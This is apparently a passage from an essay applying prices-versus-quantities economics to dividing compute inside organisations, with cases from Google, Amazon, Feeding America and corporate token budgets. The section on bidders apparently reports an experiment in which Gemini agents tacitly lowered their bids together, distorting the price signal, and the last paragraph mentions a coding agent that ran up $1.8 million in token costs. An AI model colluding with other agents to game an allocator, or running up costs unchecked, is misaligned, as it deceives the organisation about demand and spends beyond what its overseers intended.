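Fear of the worst case doesn't always lead to setting quantities. *Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) studies a buyer who purchases a good from a single supplier that alone knows its costs. An expert with specific estimates of demand and costs designs the contract, but needs approval from a cautious authority, such as a regulator or senior management. The authority accepts only contracts whose worst-case result is as good as possible. From these, the expert picks the one that looks best under the expert's own estimates.

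One family of contracts sets a quantity for each cost the supplier might report, while the other fixes a price at which the supplier must meet whatever demand arises. Mishra and colleagues prove that both families guarantee the buyer the same minimum gain. That minimum can't exceed what the buyer gains when demand is lowest and cost is highest, and in that case a contract can achieve the best trade by fixing either the price or the quantity.

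The families differ only by the expert's own estimates. Prices do better when demand is very uncertain, because the quantity adjusts by itself. Quantities do better when the expert wants high mark-ups, which limit the profit a low-cost supplier makes from its private information and mean buying little from a high-cost one. The authority's caution caps the price, and under that cap the buyer buys more from high-cost suppliers than the expert wanted.

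The result applies most directly to an organisation that buys compute from an outside supplier. It also shows that Kang's argument depends on what the regulator fears. In Mishra and colleagues' model, the authority worries that demand is lower or costs are higher than the expert thinks, and this worry alone doesn't favour either rule. Kang's regulator worries instead that the people who use the most also do the most harm. An allocator defending quotas on grounds of caution should have a specific reason to suspect that its heaviest users do the most harm.

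### Quotas that units can resell

An allocator can also fix the total amount of compute, give each unit a quota of hours, and let the units buy and sell those hours among themselves. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, credits John Dales with introducing this idea for pollution permits in 1968.

Suppose each of the 20 small units has a quota of 5 thousand hours, and ten of them have a strong week. Each of the ten weak units then holds 2 thousand hours that are worth more to a strong one. If resale is allowed, the weak units sell those hours at $5 each, which gives the same result as a $5 charge. If all 20 units are strong, none will sell at $5, so the resale price rises to $7 and total use stays at 100 thousand hours.

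For identical units on one cluster, Weitzman's algebra gives the gain from resale over fixed quotas as

σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n)/(2b).

The gain can't be negative, because trading moves hours to better uses without displacing more work elsewhere. The table shows the weekly gain over fixed quotas for the 20 units when the opportunity cost rises fast.

| Correlation of needs, ρ | $5 charge | Quotas with resale | Common charge that follows total use |
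|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $23,000 | $34,000 | $36,000 |
| 0.3 | about zero | $27,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.9 | −$69,000 | $4,000 | $13,000 |
| 1 | −$80,000 | zero | $10,000 |

Resale does better than the flat charge in every row, but the flat charge does better if the opportunity cost rises slowly. Which of the two does better depends only on whether b or d is larger, as it does for a single unit, although correlation still affects the size of the difference. Resaleable quotas avoid the swings in total use and still provide most of the benefit that made a flat charge look attractive for many units, even on a crowded cluster.

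Resale also cancels out a holding bias that all units share. If every unit overvalues an hour by a dollar, the resale price rises by a dollar and the same trades happen. Biases that differ between units still reduce the gain from resale, because they shift hours to the units that overvalue them most. If these biases are independent and typically $1 in either direction, the gain falls by $9,500 a week.

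However, units have more reason to pad their requests, because they can sell any extra hours. The allocator therefore shouldn't base quotas on what units ask for. It also shouldn't cut the quotas of units that sell, or they will keep hours they don't need. The payment must also be worth something to the seller, which rules out credits that buy only compute and expire on Sunday.

### A fee above and a subsidy below

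Resale of quotas leaves the total fixed even when the resale price shows that the total is too high or too low. In 1976 Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a remedy for this problem in pollution control. The government issues tradable permits, charges a fee for emissions that no permit covers, and pays a subsidy for unused permits. The price of a permit then can't rise above the fee or fall below the subsidy.

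On the crowded cluster, the allocator could issue quotas for 100,000 hours, sell extra hours at $6.50 and buy unused ones back at $3.50. If all 20 units are strong, they buy 10,000 extra hours and total use rises to 110,000. If all are weak, they sell 10,000 back and total use falls to 90,000. Both totals are right. In a mixed week, the units trade with each other at $5 and the total stays at 100,000.

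For a single unit, the scheme works like the two-step charge, except that the unit's total bill is different. In the first example, the unit would receive 100 thousand hours free, sell any surplus back at $4.25 and buy more at $5.75. It would still use 75 or 125 thousand hours, as before. Units may accept this scheme more easily because they pay only if they exceed the free quota.

This scheme is an ordinary charge if the fee and subsidy are both $5, and an ordinary resaleable quota if the fee is prohibitive and there is no subsidy, so a well-chosen mixture can't do worse than either. *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (Kaplow, 2010) makes a similar point about carbon. It argues that both taxes and permit schemes should be designed to match the cost of cutting emissions to the expected damage they do. Because expected damage rises more and more steeply with emissions, neither a flat tax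 nor a fixed limit on total emissions achieves this match.

To choose a good fee and subsidy, the allocator needs some knowledge of the opportunity cost above and below the planned total. If the two are set too close together, total use swings as it would under a flat charge, and if they are too far apart, they seldom take effect.

### Trading between separate clusters

Trading can do harm when the units use different chips. Suppose two units like the one in the running example use separate clusters, each with a quota of 100 thousand hours and an opportunity cost that rises fast. The strong unit buys 40 thousand hours of quota from the weak one. This badly overcrowds the strong unit's cluster, and the chips that the weak unit frees are in the other cluster. The trade makes both units better off but costs the organisation $160,000 compared with leaving the quotas alone.

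More generally, suppose an extra thousand hours for one unit raises the opportunity cost of its own next hour by d₁ and of the other unit's next hour by d₂. Weitzman's algebra then shows that trading is worthwhile only if

b > d₁ − d₂.

In a shared pool, d₁ and d₂ are equal, so trading always helps. On separate clusters, d₂ is zero, so trading helps only if b is greater than d₁, which is also the condition for a charge to beat a quota for a single unit.

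Roberton Williams found in 2002 that the choice between fixed and tradable permits depends on how well one firm's reduction in pollution can substitute for another's. If the two are poor substitutes, fixed permits can be better. Software that moves work between kinds of chip makes compute hours on different clusters better substitutes, which makes trading across clusters safer. Without such software, the allocator should restrict trading to units on the same cluster.

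### Saving hours for later

Some schemes let a unit save unused quota for a later week or borrow from a future one. Economists call this *banking and borrowing*. Weitzman studied it in a two-period model where firms know their costs for both periods at the start, but the regulator must set its policy without knowing either. He found that banking and borrowing always ranks between the best fixed price and the best fixed quantity, so one of those two simpler rules always beats it.

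Banking works partly like a price and partly like a quota. The unit moves hours between weeks until the last hour is worth the same in both, as it would if it faced a single price, but its total over the two weeks stays fixed, as under a quota. Banking therefore provides only part of the benefit of prices when prices are the better rule, and gives up some of the stability of quantities when quantities are better.

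In the letters used here, banking gains the following over fixed quotas across the two weeks:

E[(η₂ − η₁)²](b − d)/(4b²),

where E means the average and η₁ and η₂ are the two weeks' values of η. The unit gains from banking only when its weeks differ. If strong and weak weeks are unrelated, the average losses per week are as follows.

| | Quota | Banking and borrowing | $5 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
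| Opportunity cost rises slowly | $25,000 | $17,000 | $9,000 |
| Opportunity cost rises fast | $10,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

These figures overstate the benefit of banking because they assume that units foresee their needs perfectly, which real units can't do. The unit with two-week credits, which didn't know what it would need in its second week, lost $21,000 a week in the slow case. Weitzman does see a use for banking when the regulator doesn't know which slope is larger, because banking avoids the worst result of either rule.

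GPU-hours cannot be stored, so a unit that banks 2 thousand hours this week frees chips for others now and receives a claim on chips that others will want later. If all 20 small units on the crowded cluster redeem their claims in the same strong week, total use rises to 140 thousand hours when 110 thousand would be right, and the organisation loses $90,000. An allocator could prevent this by limiting how many saved hours units may redeem in a week.

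Lending between units avoids the problem. A weak unit lends 2,000 hours to a strong one and gets them back when the borrower has hours to spare. Total use doesn't change in either week, and no payment is needed. But the two units have to find each other, and the borrower may be busy when the lender needs its hours back.

Banking is more useful when the work it displaces can wait. If a batch job that loses its chips this week can run next week instead, the organisation cares mainly about total use over both weeks. Weitzman notes that banking always beats fixed quantities in this case, because an hour of compute in one week is a close substitute for an hour in the other.

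Pizer and Prest are more favourable to banking because, in their model, the regulator keeps revising its policy and firms anticipate the revisions. Permits that firms can trade over time then do better than prices if the revisions serve the public interest. If political "noise" drives some of the revisions, prices can do better, depending on how large the noise is relative to real changes in costs and benefits. Weitzman objects that the model requires the regulator and the firms to predict each other correctly. An organisation that reshuffles quotas for internal political reasons should expect units to use saved hours before the next reshuffle.

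### Bidders who lower their bids together

Resale and bidding also produce a price that can help the allocator decide whether to buy more chips. If units pay $7 for an hour of compute that the organisation could rent for $5, it should rent more. An experiment with AI agents shows how this signal can fail.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. In the version with two agents, the whole resource was worth 2 to either of them. If one agent bids 0.5, a selfish agent that considers only the current round does best by also bidding 0.5, and each gets half. They would also get half each if both bid 0.1, but would pay a fifth as much.

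Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at this selfish level. The researchers gave other agents ten rounds and a prompt explaining that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids by the same factor. The prompt also advised them to signal with a low bid, match a partner who did the same and punish one who didn't. These agents lowered their bids together. In one run, one agent soon bid 0.1 and the other 0.2. The first decided to stay at 0.1 because its profit had risen even though its share had shrunk.

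Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that one agent's gain needn't be another's loss. That somewhat overstates the result, because the prompt told these agents what to do. Agents that played many rounds without this hint mostly changed their actions slowly. So the experiment shows that agents can carry out such a plan without talking to each other, but it is weak evidence that they would think of it themselves. Still, a team that wants to save credits could easily write a similar prompt.

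Low bids can distort decisions about capacity even when they do not affect how compute is divided. If all units reduce their bids by the same factor, each keeps its share. In the run described above, the total bid for the whole resource fell from 1 to 0.3. Suppose the allocator could have doubled the capacity for 1.5. The extra capacity was worth 2, so the allocator should have bought it, but judging by a price of 0.3, it would have thought there was already too much.

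Even the selfish bids added up to only half of what the resource was worth. This gap shrinks as the number of bidders grows. By the same arithmetic, 20 identical selfish bidders would bid a total of 1.9. But adding bidders doesn't correct the price if they lower their bids together.

Hiding individual bids may help, because in groups of more than two, the agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions but not when they saw only the total. But when they saw only the total, they acted somewhat erratically, so their bids might not have been a reliable guide to capacity either.

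Sales at a posted fee are a signal of demand that is harder to manipulate. In the Roberts and Spence scheme, the allocator on the crowded cluster sells extra hours at $6.50 each, whatever units pay one another. A unit can hide its demand only by going without those hours, and doing so doesn't lower that week's fee. If units buy extra hours week after week and the organisation could rent chips for less than $6.50 an hour, it should probably rent more.

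## What organisations have tried

In 1974 Weitzman argued against economists who favoured prices. He reasoned that if prices had some basic advantage, large firms in competitive markets would set them internally and let each division pursue its own profit. Firms almost never did this, and he wrote that the price system "does not itself pass the market test" as a way of dividing resources inside a company. Ford and General Motors had run a few limited trials about a decade earlier, then gone back to ordinary planning.

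Weitzman conceded in a footnote that the conclusion isn't strictly justified. Activities inside a firm may help or harm one another in ways no price reflects, or may have increasing returns, and this may be why a single firm does them all. A large training run has both features. It is worth little until it has all its chips, and someone else's job on a few of its nodes can delay the whole run. A company built around such runs has reason to assign chips by command, even if prices would suit its other work.

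Several organisations have tried internal prices for computing, and a charity has used them to allocate food for two decades. People ran the units in nearly all these cases, so the cases provide little evidence about how AI agents respond. Few allow a direct comparison between a charge and a quota, because most organisations changed several things at once.

### An auction inside Google

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* was posted online in 2025 but written earlier. The newest works it cites are from 2008, so Google probably held the auctions it describes around then. The auctions covered processors, memory and disk space, not AI chips.

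Google gave its engineering teams budget dollars, a form of internal money, to buy long-term quotas. About 100 bidders traded quotas in about 100 pools, each covering one kind of resource in one cluster. A team listed the bundles it would accept, such as the same mix of processors and disk in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. It could also offer quota for sale. Software then ran a *clock auction*. It added up what the teams would buy at the starting prices, raised the price of every pool where demand exceeded supply, and repeated this until no shortage remained. All winners in a pool paid the same price per unit.

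Google set a resource's starting price by multiplying its cost by a weight that depended on how full the cluster was. The weight was above one in overused clusters and climbed fastest near capacity, so the price changed much more between 80 and 99 per cent full than between 15 and 40. In effect, the weights gave each cluster a rough opportunity-cost curve. Google's earlier prices were fixed, so they could not reflect the steep rise in opportunity cost near capacity.

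Google held six auctions over several months. Prices rose in oversubscribed clusters. Most purchases were in underused clusters and most sales in overused ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in the most expensive clusters and moved out, while others paid a large premium to stay because moving meant re-engineering their software. The design fits the theory in two ways. Google could see how full each cluster was, but only the teams knew how hard a move would be, and prices let them act on that knowledge. And because the auctions sold resaleable quotas, a surge in demand raised the price instead of overcrowding the cluster.

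For the last three auctions, the paper reports the gap between each winning bid and the final price, as a percentage of the final price.

| Auction | Median gap | Mean gap | Share of trades settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.92% | 6.1% | 58.9% |
| Fifth | 0.25% | 20.8% | 88.2% |
| Sixth | 0.09% | 2.0% | 50.0% |

The falling median shows that bidders learnt what prices to expect, but not that they revealed what the resources were worth to them. For the unit in the running example, 100,000 GPU-hours are worth $750,000 on average. If it bid that amount, or $7.50 an hour, and paid $5 an hour, the gap would be 50 per cent. A median gap of 0.09 per cent suggests that most teams bid close to the price they expected. A team that guessed slightly too low would then have lost resources it badly wanted, which may be one reason only half the trades in the last auction settled.

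Teams also learnt to profit from price differences between one auction and the next. According to the paper, this led Google to design a new budgeting process to encourage sharing and thrift and to "discourage hoarding and overestimating". So the market hadn't ended hoarding, and it may have given teams another reason to hoard, since they could now hope to sell quota later for more. The paper reports a significant improvement in utilisation but gives no before-and-after figures for either utilisation or hoarding.

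The auctions didn't settle how Google divides its AI chips, which planners went on assigning by hand for years.

### One credit each at Google Brain

Google Brain was a research laboratory whose staff mostly chose their own projects. The Star reports that its researchers each received credits for buying chips, at prices that moved with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind most language models), compared the system to universal basic income in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

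Equal credits and a moving price were close to what the theory recommends for small experiments. Only the researcher knew whether an idea was worth another night of compute, and the answer changed often. The moving price kept total demand within the supply. Equal credits left the researchers with the most promising work short of compute, but borrowing from colleagues who were asleep partly corrected that.

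Borrowing credits didn't work for large runs. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI before co-leading Brain, said that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to work. A researcher who borrowed 19 colleagues' credits for a month would need 19 months of their own credits to return them. Such a run needs a guaranteed block of chips, and nobody at Brain could secure one by spending credits.

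Luan believes this is how OpenAI beat Google to GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told Latent Space in 2026 that he would "somewhat agree". He had argued in a one-page memo that it was stupid to split chips and people across several efforts, and the memo led to Gemini, Google's main AI model. But some of those efforts were at DeepMind, a different laboratory, so Brain's credits can't have caused all the splitting. In the interview with Patel, Dean gave another reason for Google's late start with chatbots. The company judged them by the standards of a search engine, found that they made too many factual errors, and didn't appreciate how useful they could be despite the errors.

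Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and its leaders have since assigned most of the chips for Gemini. Shazeer told Patel that this has led to more collaboration and fewer groups building the same thing. But it also gives every group a reason to report that its work is going well and it needs more chips. He thought Brain's credits had made it easier for people to drop a failing idea. A Brain researcher who gave up on a project could use the credit for the next one, whereas a group that holds chips for a particular project may lose them by admitting failure.

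This is the problem of padded requests, with hundreds of groups reporting to the same leader. Shazeer expected Google to use some of each method. That fits the theory if leaders assign the large runs and credits pay for the small experiments.

Small projects have had an uncertain supply under the new arrangement. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg (in an article carried by The Star) that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. Google still keeps a pool of chips for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks whenever a large model is in training. The long pause may have been right, but it is hard to judge without knowing how much the last few chips added to the run and what the paused projects would have produced. Repeated pauses also give researchers a reason to hold on to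 any chips they have.

Dai said that, to get more chips, researchers now favour short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini. Another former researcher, Anna Goldie, said that Google offered her more computing power to stay. Such offers direct chips to people with good outside options, and a person's outside options are a poor guide to where an hour of chip time is worth most.

The complaints continued through 2026. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* describes researchers who can't get enough of the chips that Google rents to outside customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that securing chips for frontier research is the company's "first priority".

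Even the best division of Google's chips would leave some researchers wanting hours that are worth more elsewhere, so their complaints don't show that Google has divided the chips badly. Several of the critics had also left to found their own companies. If customers will rent any spare chip at a known price, the opportunity cost of each chip is nearly the same however many research uses, and Google could charge research groups that price out of real budgets. But a cloud customer pays this quarter, while a research result may be worth nothing for years and then benefit a different part of the company. Senior managers would have to estimate that value and set the groups' budgets to reflect it. Customers' contracts also make the opportunity cost rise more steeply in the short run, since Google can't easily take back chips it has promised to them.

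### Amazon ranks its projects

Amazon's retail division buys computing from the company's own cloud business, AWS, and expected to spend about $5.7 billion there in 2025. Paying for it didn't prevent a shortage. Data Center Dynamics, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that some retail staff went months without GPUs in early 2024. In the second half of that year, the division was short of more than 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s. Whatever AWS charged was too little to bring the division's demand down to the supply.

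Other teams at Amazon had chips they weren't using. An Amazon job advertisement, *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland*, puts idle capacity at 15 to 30 per cent of GPU allocations. It attributes this to separate allocations that teams can't fully use because demand is seasonal or jobs finish early, so teams can hold excess chips without deliberately hoarding them.

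In July 2024 Amazon started Project Greenland, which put GPUs into a central pool, and from 2025 every GPU request had to go through it. A team must show that its project is approved and ready to start, and say when it expects the benefits. Amazon ranks requests by several factors, including the financial benefit per GPU. It can also take chips back from an approved project if a more valuable one needs them.

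Greenland is a system of quotas that Amazon can revise at any time. Amazon was short thousands of GPUs, so giving them to one project meant forgoing valuable work on another, and controlling quantities was a reasonable choice. Revising the quotas often also lets Amazon correct bad allocations sooner.

The ranking can misdirect GPU-hours, though, because it uses each unit's average benefit, while the right division depends on the value of the next GPU-hour. In the running example, suppose a unit in a strong week has 125 thousand hours, worth an average of $8.88 each, and another in a weak week has 40 thousand, worth an average of $7.00. An allocator ranking by average benefit would give the next hour to the strong unit, even though that hour is worth $6.00 to the weak unit and only $5.75 to the strong one.

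The teams that want the chips supply the forecasts, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Amazon asks for detailed data and can reclaim chips from a project that disappoints, which discourages the worst exaggeration. But a team that may lose its chips at any time also has a reason to make them look busy, and usage-monitoring software can't easily distinguish useful work from work run only to keep the chips in use.

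An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider in 2025 that the shortage was over. That doesn't show that Greenland worked, because AWS was adding chips at the same time, and Data Center Dynamics gives no figure for idle capacity after the change.

In 2026, supply also tightened for ordinary processors, which AI agents use heavily. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*, citing The Information, reports that AWS told its engineers in May to cut waste and leave more capacity for customers. Engineers had been free to start their own virtual servers, usually within hours, but some now waited days. LongPort's *New Trend in Agentic AI* reports AWS's response that it still met the vast majority of internal and external needs, and that a shortage of memory hadn't changed its guidance to staff.

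InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that AWS has sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and part of 2028, but has kept some for customers who buy by the hour. Every server an engineer uses therefore comes out of a small reserve. When capacity is this tight, the theory supports firm quotas or a charge that rises with total use. A queue also limits use, but it wastes the engineers' time.

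### Food banks that bid with shares

The best measurements of a switch to internal prices come from Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue and gave it a few hours to accept. A food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the system that replaced the queue. Prendergast helped design that system, so he isn't a neutral observer.

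The queue gave food banks roughly equal amounts of food per client, as Feeding America intended. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. At one point it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank lost its place in the queue whether it accepted a load or refused it, so it had little reason to refuse.

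Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimates that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a given load under the queue as under the new system, because under the queue they didn't know when the next offer would come. Similarly, a unit might keep chips because it fears not getting them back.

The new system gives each food bank a budget of *shares*, an internal currency, in proportion to local need. Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads twice a day, and the highest bid wins. Unspent shares keep their value. Each night Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, again according to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly, and a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

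Bidding revealed preferences the planners had not known about. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of food from other sources bought small amounts of the expensive kinds and left some shares unspent. Those short of food bought in bulk, and received 66 per cent more of the cheaper food and 10 per cent more of the expensive food than under the old system. One food bank director on the design group objected at the start that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets, but he later became one of the system's keenest users.

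In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million a year by collecting food from nearer sources, and donations rose by over 100 million pounds. Altmann simulated both systems with a model of bidding and found a gain equivalent to 32.7 per cent more food, with an average of 88 per cent of food banks better off. An earlier draft put the gain at 17.1 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on modelling choices.

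Nearly everything in this case favours prices. The supply is fixed each day, so bidding changes who gets the food but can't push the total too high. The centre can't see what each food bank needs, and the value of extra food falls steeply, since another load of milk is almost worthless to a food bank whose refrigerators are full. Needs also vary mainly with local stocks, which suggests that they are only weakly correlated across food banks. Altmann attributes 93 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in those stocks.

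The shares also avoid the main weaknesses of credits. They don't expire, they buy many kinds of food, and budgets are based on need. Prendergast stresses that food banks are willing to save shares because they expect to bid for years and are likely to see a load they want soon. A long-lived team sharing a large cluster is in a similar position.

However, the queue was a poor substitute for a well-set quota. Altmann changed one feature at a time in the simulations and found that 36 per cent of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load. Another 48 per cent came from offering many loads at once instead of one after another. An allocator could get some of this second gain without prices by listing all the free GPU-hours for the week and letting units choose in turn. The gain might be smaller than in Altmann's simulations, which measured it with bidding in place.

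The auctions have lasted. Marketplace (2025) reports that Feeding America still holds them twice a day.

### Token budgets for employees

Many companies have no cluster to share and instead buy AI by the token from outside providers. If the price per token is the same however much they use, their opportunity cost is flat. The theory then clearly favours charging each team that price from a budget it could spend on other things.

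Many organisations have chosen caps instead. Constantin lists some, and Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reports that Salesforce sets monthly limits by role for its sales, customer-success and services staff. Limits by role account for differences in average need between jobs, but not for a salesperson who has an unusually useful project this month. A pilot team stayed under its budget, which may mean the limits are generous. If so, they rarely bind and do little to discourage low-value use.

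A cap is easier to defend when the practical alternative is no rule at all, as when employees never see the bill. Suppose the unit in the running example could buy any amount of compute at $5 an hour, with the organisation paying. With no rule, it would waste $250,000 a week. Charging the unit itself $5 an hour would eliminate that waste, but a crude quota of 100,000 hours would still prevent 84 per cent of it, cutting the loss to $40,000.

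Some companies had made the waste worse. Constantin reports that Amazon has scrapped a leaderboard of employees' AI use, after a year in which companies encouraged heavy use. A leaderboard gives employees a holding bias, and removing the leaderboard is easier than correcting for the bias with a higher charge.

The consulting firm Accenture seems to combine a quota with a charge. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) relays press reports of a leaked memo. Under the memo, the firm pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month, and any further use needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. Some employees had reportedly been spending as much as $1,000 a month. Accenture denies setting a firm limit and says the $29 only illustrated one part of its funding approach.

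If the scheme works as the memo describes, it suits a flat opportunity cost fairly well. Light users cost little and need no permission, while heavy users cost their project a substantial amount and its manager can judge whether the work is worth it. The weak point is the authorisation, which can turn the charge back into a quota if managers are slow or refuse by default.

Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter, but not from being left behind. This argument supports allowing more use under either charges or quotas, but doesn't by itself support removing all limits. If Cohen is right that companies underestimate what AI is worth to them, charging teams the provider's price would correct that mistake better than a higher cap, because teams that know the value would buy more.

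That depends on someone watching the bill. Tom's Hardware mentions a coding agent that ran up $1.8 million in token costs in July 2026, as much as 1,800 Salesforce employees could spend in a month at the highest limit. The price of the tokens didn't stop the agent, but a hard limit would have.
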